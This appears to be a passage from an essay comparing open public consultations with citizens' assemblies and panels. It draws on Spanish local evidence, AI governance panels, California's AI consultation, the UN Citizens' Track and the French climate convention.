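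According to the OECD's *Innovative citizen participation*, the number of deliberative bodies with a permanent place in government rose from 22 to 41 between 2020 and 2023, mostly at local or regional level. This growth is little evidence of whether governments follow their advice.

The most systematic numbers come from Spanish towns. Font et al. (2018) took a random sample of proposals from each of 39 local processes that took place between 2007 and 2011, and interviewed officials and participants to find out what had happened to each proposal. The processes included participatory budgets, strategic plans and advisory councils, but no citizens' assemblies. Of the 555 proposals whose fate was reliably known, local governments fully implemented 36%, partly implemented or modified 32%, and rejected or never carried out 32%.

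The researchers then estimated how the chances varied with the kind of proposal and process.

| Proposal or process | Fully implemented | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fits existing practice | 42% | 24% |
| Challenges existing practice | 26% | 40% |
| Strong support from both politicians and civil servants | 46% | 20% |
| Strong support from one of them or neither | 17% | 50% |
| Process with facilitators, outside consultants and good information | 45% | 23% |
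| Process with none of these | 24% | 44% |

Support inside the town hall was the strongest predictor of whether a proposal succeeded, and Font et al. accept that many of the successful proposals would probably have gone ahead anyway. The 17% figure is the most interesting because it covers proposals that at least some of the people in charge didn't strongly want, which is where any effect of participation should show up. Participation apparently changed the decision on at most about one in six of these proposals.

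A council that pays for facilitators and expert advice has probably already decided to take the results seriously, so the difference between good and bad processes may be weaker evidence for deliberation than it looks. Font et al. explain the difference in much the same way.

Comparing these rates with the 42% of issues on which US agencies made changes after comments would mean little, because the requests were so different. Many of the American requests were for clearer wording, many of the Spanish ones were for small local projects, and the French convention wanted to change the constitution. These numbers don't show that governments adopt the results of deliberation more often than requests made in open calls.

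### Citizens' panels on AI

Evidence on AI panels comes mostly from the people who run them. In 2023 the People's Panel on AI met for four days alongside the British government's AI Safety Summit. Members followed webcasts and fringe events, questioned experts who had attended the summit, and wrote recommendations. Davies, whose organisation presents the panel as part of its work, says it showed that people with no experience of AI governance could add depth to the summit's discussions. That is evidence that the members were competent, but he doesn't name a decision that the panel changed, and a panel that meets during a summit can hardly alter its agenda.

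California tried something larger in May 2026, when it opened its online programme, Engaged California, to every resident for a discussion of AI. The governor announced the resulting report in October. According to *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), participants most strongly supported holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for safe use. The governor's office says the recommendations "will help guide policy decisions", which is about as vague as the UN's statement that submissions informed its agenda. It also presents them as an addition to a framework that includes SB 53, an AI transparency law, but California passed that law in 2025, so it can't be a result of the programme. Because anyone could join, the programme, unlike a mini-public, doesn't correct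 for who turns up.

More ambitious plans are global. Davies mentions a coalition that intends to run deliberative polls in more than 100 countries. Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, propose a world citizens' assembly on how fast the most powerful AI should advance. They compare AI companies and governments to hunters who would all rather catch a stag together but will settle for a hare if they think someone else is about to leave. They think everyone could gain from a slower pace, but each side needs assurance that its rivals are slowing down too. Outside evaluators can check what a company is doing, but Landemore and Tang argue that evaluators the companies bring in won't reassure a rival government, so the arrangement also needs a witness all sides find credible.

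An open call couldn't provide that, because anyone can flood it with submissions. It is harder to say whether an assembly could. The US and Chinese governments would both have to trust how organisers chose its members and experts, and they would still decide for themselves whether to slow down.

### The Citizens' Track

Davies's UN submission requested a Citizens' Track, a more modest attempt to connect deliberation to a global decision. Conclusions from local assemblies would enter the UN process through what *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* calls "docking points", which could include a chance to contribute before the co-chairs settle the agenda or a slot on the main programme.

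His organisation had considered several designs earlier. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) included a network of partners running local dialogues within a common framework, and an expert body that would pay existing assemblies to take up questions about AI. The Track most resembles the network. A network can start small, but its results are hard to combine, because groups in Kampala and Sheffield may hear different evidence and answer slightly different questions. Someone would also have to summarise the results, and unusual ideas could be lost, as in an open call.

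Supporters launched the Track at a roundtable in Geneva on 7 July 2026, the second day of the Dialogue. Connected by Data (2026) lists a dozen co-organisers. By September they were designing a toolkit for community assemblies, according to the campaign's website, Citizens' Track on AI. They had also published recommendations for the next Dialogue. Money is short, and the University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* describes most contributions so far as in kind.

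So the Track exists as a campaign, without the UN commitment that Davies asked for. If the co-chairs again draft the structure of the Dialogue early, an assembly that reports in April 2027 will be as late as most respondents were in 2026.

Democracy International and Democracy Without Borders would go further. The Orbital's *New Report* describes their proposal for a permanent framework for global citizens' assemblies under Article 22 of the UN Charter, which allows the General Assembly to create subsidiary bodies. The framework would give assemblies a formal role, but states would have to vote for it first.

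### What an open call can do that a panel can't

An open call lets people raise points that the organiser never thought of. For example, CFG, a Brussels think tank, used its UN submission to ask for an intergovernmental expert group on common methods for auditing AI, an idea that was not on the form. OpenAI's participants had no way to make such a suggestion.

Open calls also let affected people speak for themselves, whereas random selection often leaves them out. A random sample of 150 people has a 22% chance (0.99 to the power of 150) of including no one from a group that makes up 1% of the population. For a group that makes up 0.1%, as illustrators might in a mid-sized country, the chance is 86%. Organisers can reserve seats, but only for groups they have thought of. CAST reports that some scholars want climate assemblies to include more of the people most affected by the issue, such as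 oil workers and residents of eroding coasts.

One objection to open calls is that submissions come mainly from people with time, money and a stake in the outcome. This arguably matters only when officials treat the submissions as a measure of what the public wants, rather than as a source of arguments and facts. The objection therefore applies to a tally of which themes came first at the UN, but not to California's expert report on AI.

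### What a panel can do that an open call can't

A mini-public gives a better idea than an open consultation of what ordinary people would think if they had time to study a question. Its members also have to work through their disagreements in person and settle on a position, whereas respondents to a consultation can ask for lower taxes and more spending in separate letters without anyone having to reconcile the two.

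Selection by lot doesn't remove self-selection entirely, though, because people can decline. One French member told DW that she accepted partly because she "felt strongly about the climate". Courant objects that the organisers matched members to the population on demographics without checking whether they held diverse views. The British assembly avoided this by also considering people's attitudes to climate change when selecting members.

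Because members learn from experts, whoever picks the experts can steer the result. Courant watched a representative of the ecology ministry speak to the whole convention for 50 minutes, while a think tank that favoured degrowth got five minutes. Members worked in five groups of 30, and most voted on measures they had not examined themselves. *Deliberating on climate action* (2021), based on observation of the debates, adds that the emphasis on consensus left little room for dissent. An approved measure may therefore have been considered closely by only one group and accepted by the other members out of goodwill.

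These are faults of one convention, and better organisers could fix most of them. A deeper objection is that nobody elected the convention's 150 members. Berghmans (2024) notes that their proposals were filtered despite the "no filter" mandate, and that one could argue this was right. Parliament, unlike an assembly, answers to voters. Courant's answer is to put an assembly's whole report to a referendum, and he cites studies suggesting that French voters would have approved nearly all of the convention's measures.

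### Lending legitimacy to a decision already made

Critics of both methods worry that officials use them to make a settled decision look democratic. The UN can advertise 1,532 submissions on themes that states had fixed months before. A government can choose an assembly's topic, format and speakers, and then adopt only the recommendations it already liked. Font et al. found this selective adoption in Spain.

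Consulting the public to justify a decision already made can backfire. The British government consulted on copyright and officially recorded 3% support for its own plan. The French government spent millions of euros on a convention whose members then publicly graded the government. An assembly may be especially awkward for organisers, because its members know each other and have a common text to defend, while most people who answer an open call never meet. With either method, organisers who want to show good faith can say in advance what is still undecided and publish a reason for each proposal they reject.

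### Who holds the pen

OpenAI could announce its change to the Model Spec together with the results of its exercise, whereas the UN's 2025 resolution took months of negotiation among states that disagree about much of AI policy. The number of people who had to agree explains this difference, so it is not a reason to favour recruited panels over open calls.

| | One organisation controls the text | Several institutions must agree |
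|---|---|---|
| Open call | California's experts revised their report in three months and listed the changes | The UN's themes barely moved |
| Recruited participants | OpenAI clarified a rule | A year after the French convention ended, 10% of its measures had survived intact |

The columns differ more than the rows, since both quick edits came where one organisation controlled the text. Four cases are too few to prove this, and the changes differ in size, since clarifying a sentence is a much smaller change than taxing heavy cars. Macron could have put more of the measures into force by executive decision but chose not to, so willingness matters as well as control.

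A fairer test would compare both methods with the same decision-maker. OpenAI could invite open comments on one part of its Model Spec, put the same part to a panel that has time to study it, and publish what it changed after each. At the UN, an assembly and an open call could address the same theme before the 2027 Dialogue. However, Camelli and de Mooij describe the Dialogue as a forum that doesn't negotiate texts, so neither method might have much to change.

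An organization that controls a text can also undo changes to it more easily. OpenAI could delete a sentence it added because of public input as quickly as it changed its plans for erotica. Getting a phrase into a UN resolution is much harder, but governments would have to negotiate again to remove it.
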